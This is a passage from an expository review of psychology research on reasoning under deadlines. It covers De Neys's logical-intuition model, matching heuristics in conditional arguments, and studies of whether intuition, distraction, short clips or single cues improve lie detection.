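De Neys also objects that the older account can't explain how people know when to start deliberating. Suppose deliberation begins when an intuitive answer conflicts with the logical one. If only deliberation can produce the logical answer, a person would have to deliberate before she could find out that she needed to. De Neys concludes that the signal to deliberate must come from intuition, which must therefore be able to produce both answers.

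In De Neys's model, a problem brings to mind one or more intuitive answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends mostly on practice. A child may work out 3 × 10 by adding tens, while an adult simply knows the answer. De Neys thinks that simple rules of logic and probability become automatic in the same way.

The person's uncertainty, U, depends on how close the two strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

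Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two competing answers. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3, and the person gives the stronger answer without further thought. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9. Once U passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate, which can strengthen or weaken either answer or produce a new one. Deliberation stops when U falls back below the threshold. The person can still end up with the wrong answer, because people may spend the time looking for reasons to support it.

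De Neys regards the formula as a first sketch. For example, it gives two equally weak answers the same uncertainty as two equally strong ones, and he suggests multiplying by the strengths of both answers to correct this.

Under the model, a deadline matters only when a person would otherwise have deliberated. The table shows four cases, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.6.

| Type of argument | Strength of correct answer | Strength of tempting answer | U | With free time | Under a deadline |
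|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar form | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| Partly familiar form | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Deliberates, often right | Usually wrong |
| Unfamiliar form, no tempting answer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Deliberates, often right | Guesses |
| Unfamiliar flaw in a familiar-looking argument | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Wrong | Wrong |

The first three rows show the model's main prediction, that a deadline should reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar forms of argument and more on unfamiliar ones. In the last row, however, the deadline makes no difference to the reader's error, because a reader who sees nothing to be uncertain about will accept the argument however much time she has.

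Several findings fit the main prediction. The deadline did little harm to performance in the experiment by Thompson and colleagues, as the model predicts for simple problems. They cite other work in which logic interfered with judgements of belief on easy problems, while belief interfered more with judgements of logic on the hardest ones. They do not expect even very able people to have correct intuitions about complicated syllogisms.

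Training studies test the role of practice more directly. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) ran four two-response studies to see whether a short explanation of the logic improves people's first answers or only their ability to correct them. They used group-size problems and problems in which people wrongly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They concluded that training favours logical intuitions over stereotypical ones. Purcell and colleagues, using puzzles like the bat and the ball, found that training also reduced the harm done by a memory load. This is close to the model's prediction, although with a memory load instead of a deadline. De Neys himself says there is still little direct evidence that practice creates logical intuitions.

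### Logic or matching words?

A quick answer can be logically correct without being based on logic. For example, four arguments can start from the premise that if a patient has the liver disease, the enzyme is raised.

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Do the parts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | The enzyme is raised | Yes | Yes |
| The patient has the disease | The enzyme is not raised | No | No |
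| The enzyme is raised | The patient has the disease | No | Yes |
| The enzyme is raised | The patient does not have the disease | No | No |

In the first and third arguments, the second premise and the conclusion repeat the two parts of the "if" statement unchanged. In the other two, the conclusion reverses one of the parts. A reader who accepts any argument whose parts match will get the first two right, so she would look logical in an experiment that used only those two. But she will also accept the third argument, which is the flawed step in the liver case, an error logicians call affirming the consequent.

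Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, used all four types to separate logic from matching. They asked 202 students to judge some arguments by logic and others by the believability of the conclusion, then taught them which forms are valid and why, and tested them again. If logical intuitions had influenced the judgements of believability, the third argument should have had no advantage over the fourth, since both are invalid.

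Before training, students judging believability accepted conclusions of the first type 48 percentage points more often than those of the second, and conclusions of the third type 46 points more often than those of the fourth. These figures include a second pair of forms with the same design. Validity made almost no difference once the parts matched.

Training then changed judgements of logic much more than judgements of belief. The advantage of matching over non-matching invalid arguments fell from 81 points to 50 when students judged logic and from 46 to 37 when they judged belief. The drop for belief was too small for the researchers to be confident that it was real. In a second experiment, with 130 students, simpler arguments and more thorough training, the advantage fell from 93 points to 21 for judgements of logic and did not fall for judgements of belief.

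Defenders of logical intuition can reply that one lesson is too short to make a new rule automatic. Ghasemi and colleagues answer that the lesson was meant to activate rules the students already half knew, but they agree that longer training should be tested. There was also some sign of real sensitivity to logic in the second experiment, where matching affected judgements of belief more when the matching argument was also valid (72 points, against 55). Nobody in these experiments had a deadline, so the results apply to hurried people only if judging believability is a good stand-in for quick thinking.

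A companion study, *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025), did set a time limit, giving students seven seconds to read and answer each of twenty arguments. The arguments contained made-up words, so students could not rely on what they knew about the subject. A typical invalid argument ran: if a fish is a dorp, it is a vell; it is a vell; so it is a dorp. In the first experiment, 94 students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones. In the second, which began with 151 students, they accepted 63% of the valid arguments and 62% of the invalid ones.

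These averages give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.20 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. The acceptance threshold was about −0.5 in the first and −0.3 in the second, so students clearly leaned towards accepting arguments. Under time pressure, they could barely tell which arguments were valid. But Kosourikhina and Handley did not give the same arguments to anyone without a time limit, so their experiments can't show how much of this failure the seven-second limit caused.

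The time limit may not have been the biggest problem. In the main task, the same students judged arguments in ordinary words and could take as long as they wanted, though most answered within a few seconds. They accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 72% of the time in the first experiment and 73% in the second.

Kosourikhina and Handley also question the usual evidence that people sense a conflict between logic and belief. In their first experiment, students were more confident about invalid arguments with believable conclusions (72 out of 100) than about invalid arguments with unbelievable ones (66). On the logical-intuition view, they should have been less confident about the believable ones, because that is where logic and belief conflict. The result makes sense if the invalid arguments seemed valid to the students, since a believable conclusion would then give them no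 reason for doubt. Earlier studies, including the one by Bago and De Neys, often averaged over several forms of argument, which could have hidden this reversal.

Some evidence is more favourable to quick reasoning. Newman, Gibb and Thompson found in 2017 that people under a deadline were slightly more likely to accept valid arguments than invalid ones, and that the difference grew when they had time to reflect. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, the same researchers also found that time limits made people less willing to affirm the consequent. Time pressure may sometimes make readers more cautious about these arguments, as it did in Evans, Handley and Bacon's experiments on conditional arguments.

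People may accept the third type of argument for reasons other than matching. If few other conditions raise the enzyme, a raised level is good evidence for the disease, even though it doesn't prove it. People may therefore accept the conclusion because they judge it probable enough. They may also read "if" as "if and only if", which would make the argument valid. Ghasemi and colleagues think this reading is uncommon, because people accept the first type of argument more often than the third.

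Matching can't explain the results with group-size problems, since these have no premises and conclusions to compare. But Ghasemi and colleagues point out that a person can still solve them without any understanding of probability, just by choosing the larger group.

De Neys anticipated much of this criticism. In 2023 he allowed that quick answers might rely on surface features that usually go together with validity, and his model requires only that intuitions compete, whatever produces them. Kosourikhina and Handley agree that their results are compatible with this version. But if intuitions rely on surface features, they can help people detect unsound arguments only when those arguments look different from sound ones.

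### One process or two?

Rachel Stephens, who co-wrote the matching study, has also worked with colleagues on models that do not assume a division between intuition and deliberation. In these models, which apply signal detection theory to arguments, a reader forms a single impression of an argument's strength and accepts the argument if that impression passes a threshold. The threshold can differ between tasks, so a reader might set a higher one when asked whether a conclusion must follow than when asked whether it is plausible. Time pressure would then make the impression less accurate, shift the threshold or do both, without switching off a separate kind of thinking.

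Stephens and colleagues showed that many findings once thought to require two processes are consistent with a single impression of an argument's strength. They compared two kinds of judgement across many conditions. If both judgements depend on that one impression, a change in conditions that raises one should never lower the other.

The judgements of logic and belief in the matching study broke this rule in both experiments, so a single quantity can't explain them. Ghasemi and colleagues note that a single-process model with more than one adjustable part might still fit. The data also include the effects of training people in logic, and that training may be what separates the two kinds of judgement.

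De Neys thinks his criticism of the older account applies whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. For a hurried reviewer, that question matters less than which features of an argument her first impression responds to.

### Fallacies that look like valid arguments

The liver argument is hard to catch on any of these views because its parts match and its conclusion is believable, so it would suit a writer trying to get a bad inference past a reviewer. If the writer instead concluded from the raised enzyme that the patient did not have the disease, the reviewer would probably notice the mismatch at once.

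In De Neys's model, a reviewer without medical training belongs in the last row of the table of strengths. Accepting the argument comes easily to her, and her uncertainty stays low because no other answer competes with it. She will probably accept it whether she has thirty seconds or ten minutes, unless something prompts her to look again. A liver specialist might immediately think of other conditions that raise the enzyme. She would then be uncertain and need time to decide between the two answers. A deadline could therefore harm the specialist more than the novice, although the specialist would still be more likely to be right.

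An unbelievable conclusion can prompt people to check the reasoning. In Kosourikhina and Handley's second experiment, students judging arguments with ordinary words rejected 81% of the invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 27% when it was believable. The reviewer could therefore try the same reasoning on a case with an absurd conclusion, like the one about steam engines. But thinking of such a case takes time, and she first has to suspect that she needs one.

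The second training experiment showed that teaching people the form also helps when they deliberately judge logic. But those students had no time limit and knew they were looking for invalid arguments. Ghasemi and colleagues did not test whether the students would still catch the error within a few seconds in the middle of a paragraph about a patient.

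## The view that intuition catches lies better than deliberation

If people can sometimes sense a bad inference before they can explain it, perhaps they can sense a lie in the same way. Some psychologists think deliberation makes people worse at detecting lies, which is a bolder claim than De Neys makes about logic. If they are right, people should detect lies better when they have no chance to deliberate.

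### Why thinking might hurt

The argument for intuition starts from people's mistaken beliefs about liars. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, report that most people expect liars to smile, blink and gesture more and to avoid eye contact, although liars and truth-tellers don't differ in these ways. An implausible story, or one short on detail, is a more useful sign of lying. Someone who stops to think may base their judgment on whether the speaker looked away, which is unrelated to lying. Without time to think, they would have to go by their overall impression, which might reflect better cues.

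A second argument comes from Ap Dijksterhuis's unconscious thought theory, which holds that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once and weighs them badly, while the mind can combine many more when attention is elsewhere. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* (Moi and Shanks, 2015) describes an experiment in which Dijksterhuis asked people to choose between options such as cars, each with twelve features. About 60% of those distracted by another task chose the best option, compared with about 25% of those who had thought it over. A later replication with 399 people found no advantage for the distracted group.

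The premise about false beliefs is also open to doubt. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested it in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* by combining many earlier studies, and concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, whatever they say they look for. They blame errors mainly on the weakness of the cues. But they also conclude that people's intuitive notions about deception are more accurate than their explicit knowledge, so deliberation could still make judgments worse if it led people to apply their stated beliefs.

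Stel and colleagues tried to show this by having participants watch suspects deny stealing money. Some participants had to squint while watching, which had made people less trusting in a pilot study. Squinting made people worse at recognising truth-tellers in particular, partly because they relied more on false cues. This gives the argument some support, but squinting is a very indirect way to make someone deliberate. Distrust could also have made participants harder to convince, which by itself would lead them to call more truth-tellers liars.

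### Distraction after watching

The strongest results for this view come from *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach, 2013), which reports five experiments with 601 people. In the first, 66 people watched videos of eight men describing an internship, which four of the men had invented. A control group knew from the start that some speakers might be lying, and gave their verdicts straight after the videos. Everyone else learned this only after the videos ended, then spent three minutes either thinking about who had lied or working on a word puzzle. The puzzle group gave the most accurate verdicts.

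Wu, Mei and Yan (2019), in *Do Not Think Carefully?*, calculate that distracted people scored on average about 20 percentage points higher than deliberators across the five experiments. Distracted people's d′ was about 0.6 higher in the first four. This would be a remarkable improvement in a field where people usually get about 54% right.

The fifth experiment examined which cues people had used. Distracted judges relied on five, including shifts of posture and pleasant facial expressions, and four of these distinguished liars from truth-tellers. The other groups relied on two cues each, none of which did. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, are otherwise fairly sympathetic to this research, but they doubt this finding because the supposedly useful cues look to them like ordinary stereotypes about liars.

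None of this is evidence for hurrying, because the distracted group had as much time before answering as the group that deliberated, and three minutes more than the control group. If the effect is real, it is a reason to take a break before deciding.

Moi and Shanks tried to reproduce Reinhard's finding that distraction helps people detect lies. In the original experiment, only the control group had known to look for lies while watching, so Moi and Shanks told no one until the videos ended. In their first experiment, 116 people watched eight speakers describe a holiday, half of them untruthfully. All three groups did slightly worse than chance, possibly because the speakers were good liars. For the second experiment, they told new speakers to display some of the cues that Reinhard's distracted judges had used, such as more silent pauses when lying. Overall accuracy rose from 46.6% to 55.8%,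 but distraction still gave no advantage.

Wu and colleagues then ran two laboratory studies with students in China. They worried that deliberators in earlier experiments, who had to think about eight videos from memory, could have mixed them up. So in their second study, deliberators watched each video twice before judging it, while the distracted group watched it once and then did Sudoku for two minutes. The table gives the average d′ in all four experiments for people who watched videos.

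| Experiment | Judges | Immediate verdict | After distraction | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moi and Shanks, first | 116 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Moi and Shanks, second | 110 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues, first | 70 | −0.08 | −0.12 | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, second | 70 | not tested | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The averages for Moi and Shanks's groups are uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so they could have missed a small benefit from distraction, but they should have detected one of 0.6. They estimate that their data are about five times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has one. One objection to Wu's study, which doesn't apply to Moi and Shanks's, is that participants knew from the beginning that they would be judging lies, so some may have made up their minds before they started the Sudoku.

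Other participants in Wu's second study read transcripts instead of watching videos. They got 63% right after deliberating and 58% after distraction. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if deliberating helps more with words than with faces.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher and one of the view's main critics, admits in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior* (2019) that Reinhard's results look compelling. He counts five experiments for the effect and four against. He expects psychologists to abandon the idea eventually, though he says nobody knows why the results differ. The choice of speakers may be the reason. Sporer and Ulatowska point out that most of these experiments used ten speakers or fewer, and a few unusually good or bad liars can change the result. This problem weakens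 the failed replications as well as the original findings. But all five favourable experiments came from one team, and two other teams failed to find the effect with different speakers in different countries.

### Reactions to photographs of liars

In 2014, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues tried to measure unconscious lie detection. In the second of their two experiments, 66 people watched two interrogations, one of a liar and one of a truth-teller. When asked directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time. They then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into categories. Before each word, a photograph of one of the suspects appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for them to see consciously. They sorted "deceitful" faster after the liar's photograph and "honest" faster after the truth-teller's. The researchers concluded that people detect liars unconsciously and that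 conscious thought interferes. The press reported this as advice to trust one's instincts.

Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed the data in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*. On average, people were 4.4 milliseconds faster when the photograph matched the word. But an individual's sorting times typically varied by about 147 milliseconds from one word to the next, so the difference was equivalent to a d′ of about 0.03. Franz and von Luxburg tried two methods of using the sorting times to work out whether a photograph matched its word. One was right 50.6% of the time and the other 49.3%. Even the best cut-off for each person, chosen with the answers already known, reached only 54%.

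A tiny difference can be statistically reliable if researchers average over enough trials. Such a difference shows that something about the suspects affected people's reactions, but it would be almost useless for deciding whether a particular suspect was lying.

Levine has a separate objection, which he first made with Charles Bond. Ten Brinke's participants did unusually badly when they answered directly, which made the unconscious measure look good by comparison. The unconscious measure's effect sizes, which measure how far the average result was from chance relative to the variation between people, were 0.32 and 0.27 in the two experiments. Both are lower than 0.41, the average for direct judgements in earlier research, even though people are generally considered poor at detecting lies directly.

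### Asking about something other than lying

Researchers can also use the indirect method, in which they ask people to rate something other than honesty, such as whether a speaker is thinking hard, and treat a "yes" as a verdict of lying. In one successful example, *Indirect Detection of Deception* (Hart, Fillmore and Griffith, 2009), students watched a video in which half of the speakers told some lies. Students who looked for changes in a speaker's behaviour or speech identified the liars more accurately than those who looked for lies.

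Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, argue that such results can be explained without an unconscious ability. If liars tend to think harder than truth-tellers, anyone who can see that a speaker is thinking hard will partly tell the two groups apart. The researcher who chose the question supplies the knowledge that hard thinking goes with lying. Street and Vadillo also cite a review by Bond, Levine and Hartwig, in which indirect judgements were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of studies. The studies in which indirect judgements succeeded had asked about useful cues, such as how cooperative the speaker was. In another experiment, Street and Richardson found that direct judgements also improved when people attended to a useful cue.

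In a 2021 article, Sporer and Ulatowska reply to Levine and to Street and Vadillo. They agree that researchers have not yet shown that unconscious processes are involved, but they want to keep the indirect method, which they consider a separate matter. They mainly object that the critics rely on Bond's review, which uses old data. Most of the studies of cues in that review date from 1970 to 1997 and concern body language and tone of voice. Sporer and Ulatowska cite newer reviews that find larger differences in what liars and truth-tellers say, such as how much detail they give.

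This is a reasonable defence of indirect questions, but it doesn't support the view that intuition works better than deliberation. Sporer and Ulatowska say that using these verbal cues properly normally takes conscious analysis, repeated reading and intensive training, and they cite earlier work recommending a three-week training programme. They mention one study in which quick ratings picked up some of the cues, but suggest using such ratings only for preliminary screening.

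A weaker version of the claim is that people like or trust liars a little less without knowing why. *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* (van ’t Veer, Gallucci and colleagues, 2015) reports some evidence for this from a preregistered experiment. Its 155 participants rated liars 4.6 out of 7 on average for trustworthiness and truth-tellers 5.0, though their direct judgments of who was lying were close to chance. As with the sorting times, such a small average difference is little help in judging any one speaker. If anything, the gap in trust grew when participants were warned that they might hear lies, which counts somewhat against the idea that looking for lies makes people's impressions less accurate.

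### Shorter clips

The best-known result supporting this view comes from Albrechtsen's 2007 thesis, *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, which led to a 2009 paper with Meissner and Susa. In the paper's first experiment, 80 people judged ten statements, half of them lies. Some watched each three-minute video in full, while others saw only three five-second clips from it. The people who saw the clips were more accurate. Only the experiments with short clips limited how long people could observe a speaker.

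The second experiment, with 120 people, varied cognitive load. Some participants did another task while watching, some only watched, and some had to give reasons for their verdicts. The results again favoured intuition. Other experiments with a second task are harder to use as evidence, because reviewers disagree about what an earlier one by Feeley and Young found. Wu and colleagues cite it as showing that distraction helps, while Street and Vadillo cite it as showing the opposite.

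A simpler explanation than intuition for the result with clips is that fifteen seconds of video contain little of the story, so viewers have to go by the speaker's manner. Street and Vadillo argue that relying on manner will hurt viewers' judgments unless the speakers in that experiment happen to give themselves away by it, in which case it will help. They cite a 2015 experiment by Street and Masip in which people who saw short clips did worse.

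In an Ontario Tech University thesis, *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, 262 people judged twelve speakers from clips of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 seconds, or from the full recording. The seven groups did not differ significantly in how well they told lies from truths, how readily they believed the speakers in general, or how long they took to answer. With only about 37 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

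People who saw five seconds of the recording did not clearly do better or worse than people who saw all of it. If deliberation gets in the way, the five-second group should have done best, and if lie detection depends on careful checking, the full-recording group should have. The result suggests that the rest of the recording added little that people could use. They may have picked up the useful cues in the first few seconds, or there may have been almost none at any length.

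There is no good evidence that speed makes people better at detecting lies, though it may not make them much worse when they judge a speaker's manner. In both of Moi and Shanks's experiments, people who answered at once did about as well as those who waited three minutes. Similarly, *Intuitive Judgments of Strangers Are More Popular but Not More Accurate* (2026) reports that people prefer to go with their gut when judging strangers' personalities but are no more accurate when they do.

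Written messages differ because a reader who runs out of time may never reach the part that reveals the deception. In *Email fraud*, a study of why people fall for scam emails, participants under time pressure made fewer correct decisions, although the effect was small. The reviewer of the liver argument is in a similar position, since she has no face or voice to judge and could not read as far as the bad inference in five seconds.

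## The view that weak evidence, not lack of time, limits lie detection

Many researchers think people detect lies poorly because most liars give away very little. If so, watching for longer gives an observer little more useful evidence, so a deadline makes little difference. The first evidence for this view is that hundreds of experiments have produced similar results.

### An average of 54%

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. Usually half of the messages were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies.

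The average d′ was 0.24, far below the 1.10 of Ann, the invented reviewer. The average rates imply an acceptance threshold of about −0.17, a mild lean towards believing. In these studies, the percentage of correct answers correlated almost perfectly with d′ (0.99), so the 54% does reflect poor discrimination.

Average accuracy for separate groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme averages came from small studies, and studies with thousands of judgements all had averages close to 54%. The studies differed more in how readily people believed the speakers than in how accurate they were. Groups that caught more of the lies tended to believe fewer of the truths (a correlation of −0.53).

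One objection is that students telling unimportant lies in a laboratory have little reason to give themselves away. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that lies and truths were slightly easier to tell apart when speakers were motivated, by 0.17 of a standard deviation. But a comparison across all the studies showed no such advantage. In that comparison, motivated speakers looked less honest on video, and Bond and DePaulo suspect that fear of being disbelieved makes even truthful people look like liars.

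Accuracy in detecting lies depends much more on who is speaking than on who is judging. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2021) analysed an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight questions, four of them untruthfully, and judged one another's answers. Of the more than 19,000 judgements, 55% were correct. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between judges and 8 between speakers. Some speakers are easy to judge, while others look honest when they lie or dishonest when they tell the truth.

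### Poor judges or poor cues?

Low accuracy could mean that people look for the wrong cues, or that there are few good cues to find. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, Hartwig and Bond separated these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgements made from uncertain cues.

In this model, accuracy is the correlation between who lied and whom the judges disbelieved. It is the product of three other correlations:

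accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

The predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula can identify liars from cues such as pauses and details. The predictability of verdicts is how well a second formula, using the same cues, can identify the people whom judges will call liars. It is low if judges are inconsistent or respond to something the researchers did not measure. The match is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree, so it is low if judges rely on the wrong cues. Hartwig and Bond estimated:

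0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match is close to perfect, so the use of wrong cues can explain little of people's inaccuracy. Better evidence would raise accuracy more than perfect judgment would. If judges always applied the best available formula, the match and the predictability of verdicts would both be 1, but accuracy would rise only to 0.36. If judges stayed the same but lying became as predictable as the things people judge in other fields, where the equivalent figure averages 0.80, accuracy would rise to 0.47.

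The results for single cues are similar. Across 57 cues, the average strength of the correlation was about 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with being judged a liar. People rightly tend to disbelieve accounts that are short on detail, but they give this cue too much weight (0.37 with being judged a liar, against 0.20 with actual lying). Speakers who seem incompetent are often judged to be lying (0.59), although the few studies of the question found almost no connection with actual lying (0.02).

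The figure of 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because no study measured it directly. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. They also had to assume that what one formula misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If the two are related as strongly as they usually are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, the predictability of lying would be the lowest of the three figures.

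A deadline affects the judge but doesn't change the speaker's cues. It can make judges less consistent or lead them to rely on worse cues, but they have little accuracy to lose. If hurried judges lost all their ability to tell lies from truths, their average score would fall only from 54% to 50%. So an experiment that finds no effect of time pressure may show only that the task was already nearly impossible.

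This reasoning does not carry over to fallacies such as the one in the liver argument, where all the evidence is on the page.

### Why people lean towards belief

Weak cues explain why people are often wrong, but not why they believe more speakers than they should. Timothy Levine and Chris Street, who both criticised the research on unconscious lie detection, explain this bias differently.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people presume honesty when they communicate. The possibility that a speaker is lying usually doesn't occur to them unless something triggers suspicion. If the trigger is strong enough, they look for evidence and may conclude that they have heard a lie. Levine drew partly on Gilbert's theory, but he thinks the presumption of honesty is useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

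Believing people by default can be useful when most statements are true. If 90% of statements were true, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, whereas people who recognised truths and lies at the rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60% of the time. But the believer would miss every lie, which is why Levine says believing by default leaves people open to deception.

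In *ALIED*, Street (2015) argues that people's tendency to believe others is an informed guess. His adaptive lie detector account distinguishes evidence about a particular statement, such as a confession or a lack of detail, from general knowledge about the situation, such as how often people lie in it. In his account, people rely on evidence about the statement when it is good and on general knowledge when that evidence is weak, as cues to lying usually are.

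The theories differ most clearly about places where lying is common. Street predicts that people there will lean towards disbelief, and that they can do so as quickly and easily as they lean towards belief elsewhere. Levine's theory allows for suspicion, but in his first experiment, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even people whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief. He reports that he has never seen a lean towards disbelief in his own data.

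Street and Levine also disagree about what happens as the evidence improves. In Street's account, general knowledge should gradually lose influence as cues get better, while Levine holds that evidence has to cross a threshold before it changes how a person is thinking. Street objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, which makes truth-default theory hard to refute because anything that leads someone to call a statement a lie can be counted as a trigger afterwards. Levine and Street (2024) have since compared the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*.

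Neither theory is mainly about time, but Levine's implies that people in a hurry are more likely to miss whatever would have made them suspicious, and so to go on believing, while Street's implies that they rely more on what they expect. An experiment that puts time pressure on people who expect mostly lies could therefore help to decide between the theories.

Most existing experiments are a poor test of Levine's central claim because they ask people outright whether a speaker is lying, which brings the possibility to mind. A reviewer whose job is to look for bad arguments also has that possibility in mind, at least when she starts work.

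### Knowing the facts of the case

If weak cues are the main problem, people should detect lies much better when they have better evidence, and in experiments they do. Blair, Levine and Shaw showed in 2010 that people were better at detecting lies about a crime when they knew some facts about it, such as where it happened and what was stolen. According to Street, knowing these facts helped only if the researchers encouraged people to pay attention to them. He also cites a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues in which people who knew the motive behind a statement judged it almost perfectly.

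Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's estimate that useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75%. Levine also cites a 2001 study in which students got 69% right when the interviews concerned matters on their own campus, but otherwise did little better than chance. On campus matters, they could compare what a speaker said with what they already knew, so they were not necessarily better at reading people.

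Outside the laboratory, people often catch lies through information other than the liar's behaviour. Sanchez describes a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, later replicated several times, which asked people about lies they had discovered. They had discovered most of them hours, weeks or months after the liar told them, and usually through such information. People can't report lies they never discovered, so the study doesn't show how often this information becomes available, but it does suggest that a liar's manner seldom reveals the lie.

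This also qualifies the claim that time matters little, because extra time may be valuable for checking a message even if it is useless for rereading it. If the enzyme level in the liver argument were a lie, one minute with the laboratory sheet would help the reviewer more than nine more minutes with the paragraph, but a thirty-second limit wouldn't allow that minute.

### Relying on one good cue

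Bruno Verschuere and his colleagues agree that most cues are weak but think people could make better use of the best one, which is how detailed an account is. Truthful accounts tend to contain more detail than lies, probably because truth-tellers can draw on a real memory, while any detail a liar invents could expose him. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how detailed a statement was, or whether it contained verifiable details, and to ignore everything else.

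The table summarises their nine studies. For the first seven, it gives the difference, in standard deviations, between people's average ratings of honest and deceptive statements.

| Study | Who judged what | Using one good cue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students, handwritten alibis | 0.89 (verifiable details) | 0.10 (any cue) |
| 2 and 3 | 338 people online, the same alibis | 1.11 (detail), 1.05 (verifiable details) | 0.06 (any cue) |
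| 4 | 192 people, German interview transcripts | 0.75 (detail) | 0.01 (any cue) |
| 5 | 150 people, some told that the aim was to detect lies | 0.97 if told, 1.02 if not (detail) | none |
| 6 | 4 interviewers, 44 live interviews | 1.86 (detail) | none |
| 7 | 171 people, videos | 1.73 (detail) | 0.21 (looking away) |
| 8 | Transcripts, one cue or several | 58.9% correct (detail) | 54.3% correct (several cues) |
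| 9 | As in study 8, with a fixed rule for the single cue | 66.4% correct (detail) | 59.1% correct (several cues) |

The first seven results show how consistently people gave honest statements higher ratings on average. A person can do that while still misjudging many individual statements, so these results are not directly comparable with the usual 54% accuracy, nor are they values of d′. For studies 2 and 3, Verschuere and colleagues also calculated that the ratings would classify between 65% and 70% of statements correctly. That calculation averaged many people's ratings of each statement, an advantage that a reviewer working alone would not have.

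Study 6 came closest to real work. The interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and, following a fixed rule, judged anyone who scored 6 or more truthful. They correctly classified 91% of truth-tellers and 67% of liars, or 79% overall. This is impressive for decisions made on the spot, but there were only 44 interviews, and no other interviewers judged the same people without the rule.

Studies 8 and 9 tested whether ignoring the other cues helps. The comparison groups judged detail along with emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. In both studies, people using detail alone were more accurate.

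Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated both comparisons with 549 people. Accuracy was 64.2% for people using several cues, 67% for those using detail with a fixed rule, and 62.4% for those using detail without one. The advantage seen in study 8 disappeared, and the data were about 17 times as likely if there was no advantage as if there was one. Zickfeld and Elbæk count study 9 as replicated, but its advantage shrank from about seven percentage points to three. By their calculation, the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the advantage was real as if it was not, which is hardly any evidence either way.

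The replication makes it doubtful that people do better simply because they ignore the other cues. The fixed rule may matter more, since it sets how much detail is enough. Pointing people to useful cues of any kind may also help, since all three groups did well by the standards of this field. An unbiased judge who is right 67% of the time has a d′ of about 0.9, nearly four times the average that Bond and DePaulo found.

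People might also stop relying on detail when they can see the speaker's face. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, which reports three studies with 109, 88 and 144 people. The rule was again to believe any statement that scored 6 or more for detail. In all three studies, people using the rule were more accurate than people who judged however they liked. In the first study, watching a video instead of reading the text did not reduce accuracy.

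In the other two studies, truth-tellers looked away and liars kept eye contact, the reverse of what most people expect. This made the rule less effective even though the rule ignores gaze, which may have happened because people scored speakers who already seemed honest higher for detail.

The single-cue method looks suited to hurried work because it replaces a vague impression with one question, but none of the nine studies tested whether it still works in ten seconds. Judgements in study 4 took about a minute per statement, with no deadline. The method's usefulness also depends on liars not knowing about it, since those who do can add invented details or have a language model add them. It would not help with the liver argument either, because a fallacy can be as detailed as a sound argument.

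### Deciding early and dividing attention

Jaume Masip and his colleagues suspected that researchers had underestimated people's ability to detect lies by showing them clips of a minute or less. They argued that such clips give viewers too little information to reason about, so viewers fall back on believing the speaker. In *Observers' decision moment in deception detection experiments* (2006), Masip, Garrido and Herrero showed 54 students videos of people answering three questions about a staged theft, with each answer lasting about 50 seconds. After all three answers, the students said whether the speaker had lied and during which answer they had made up their minds.

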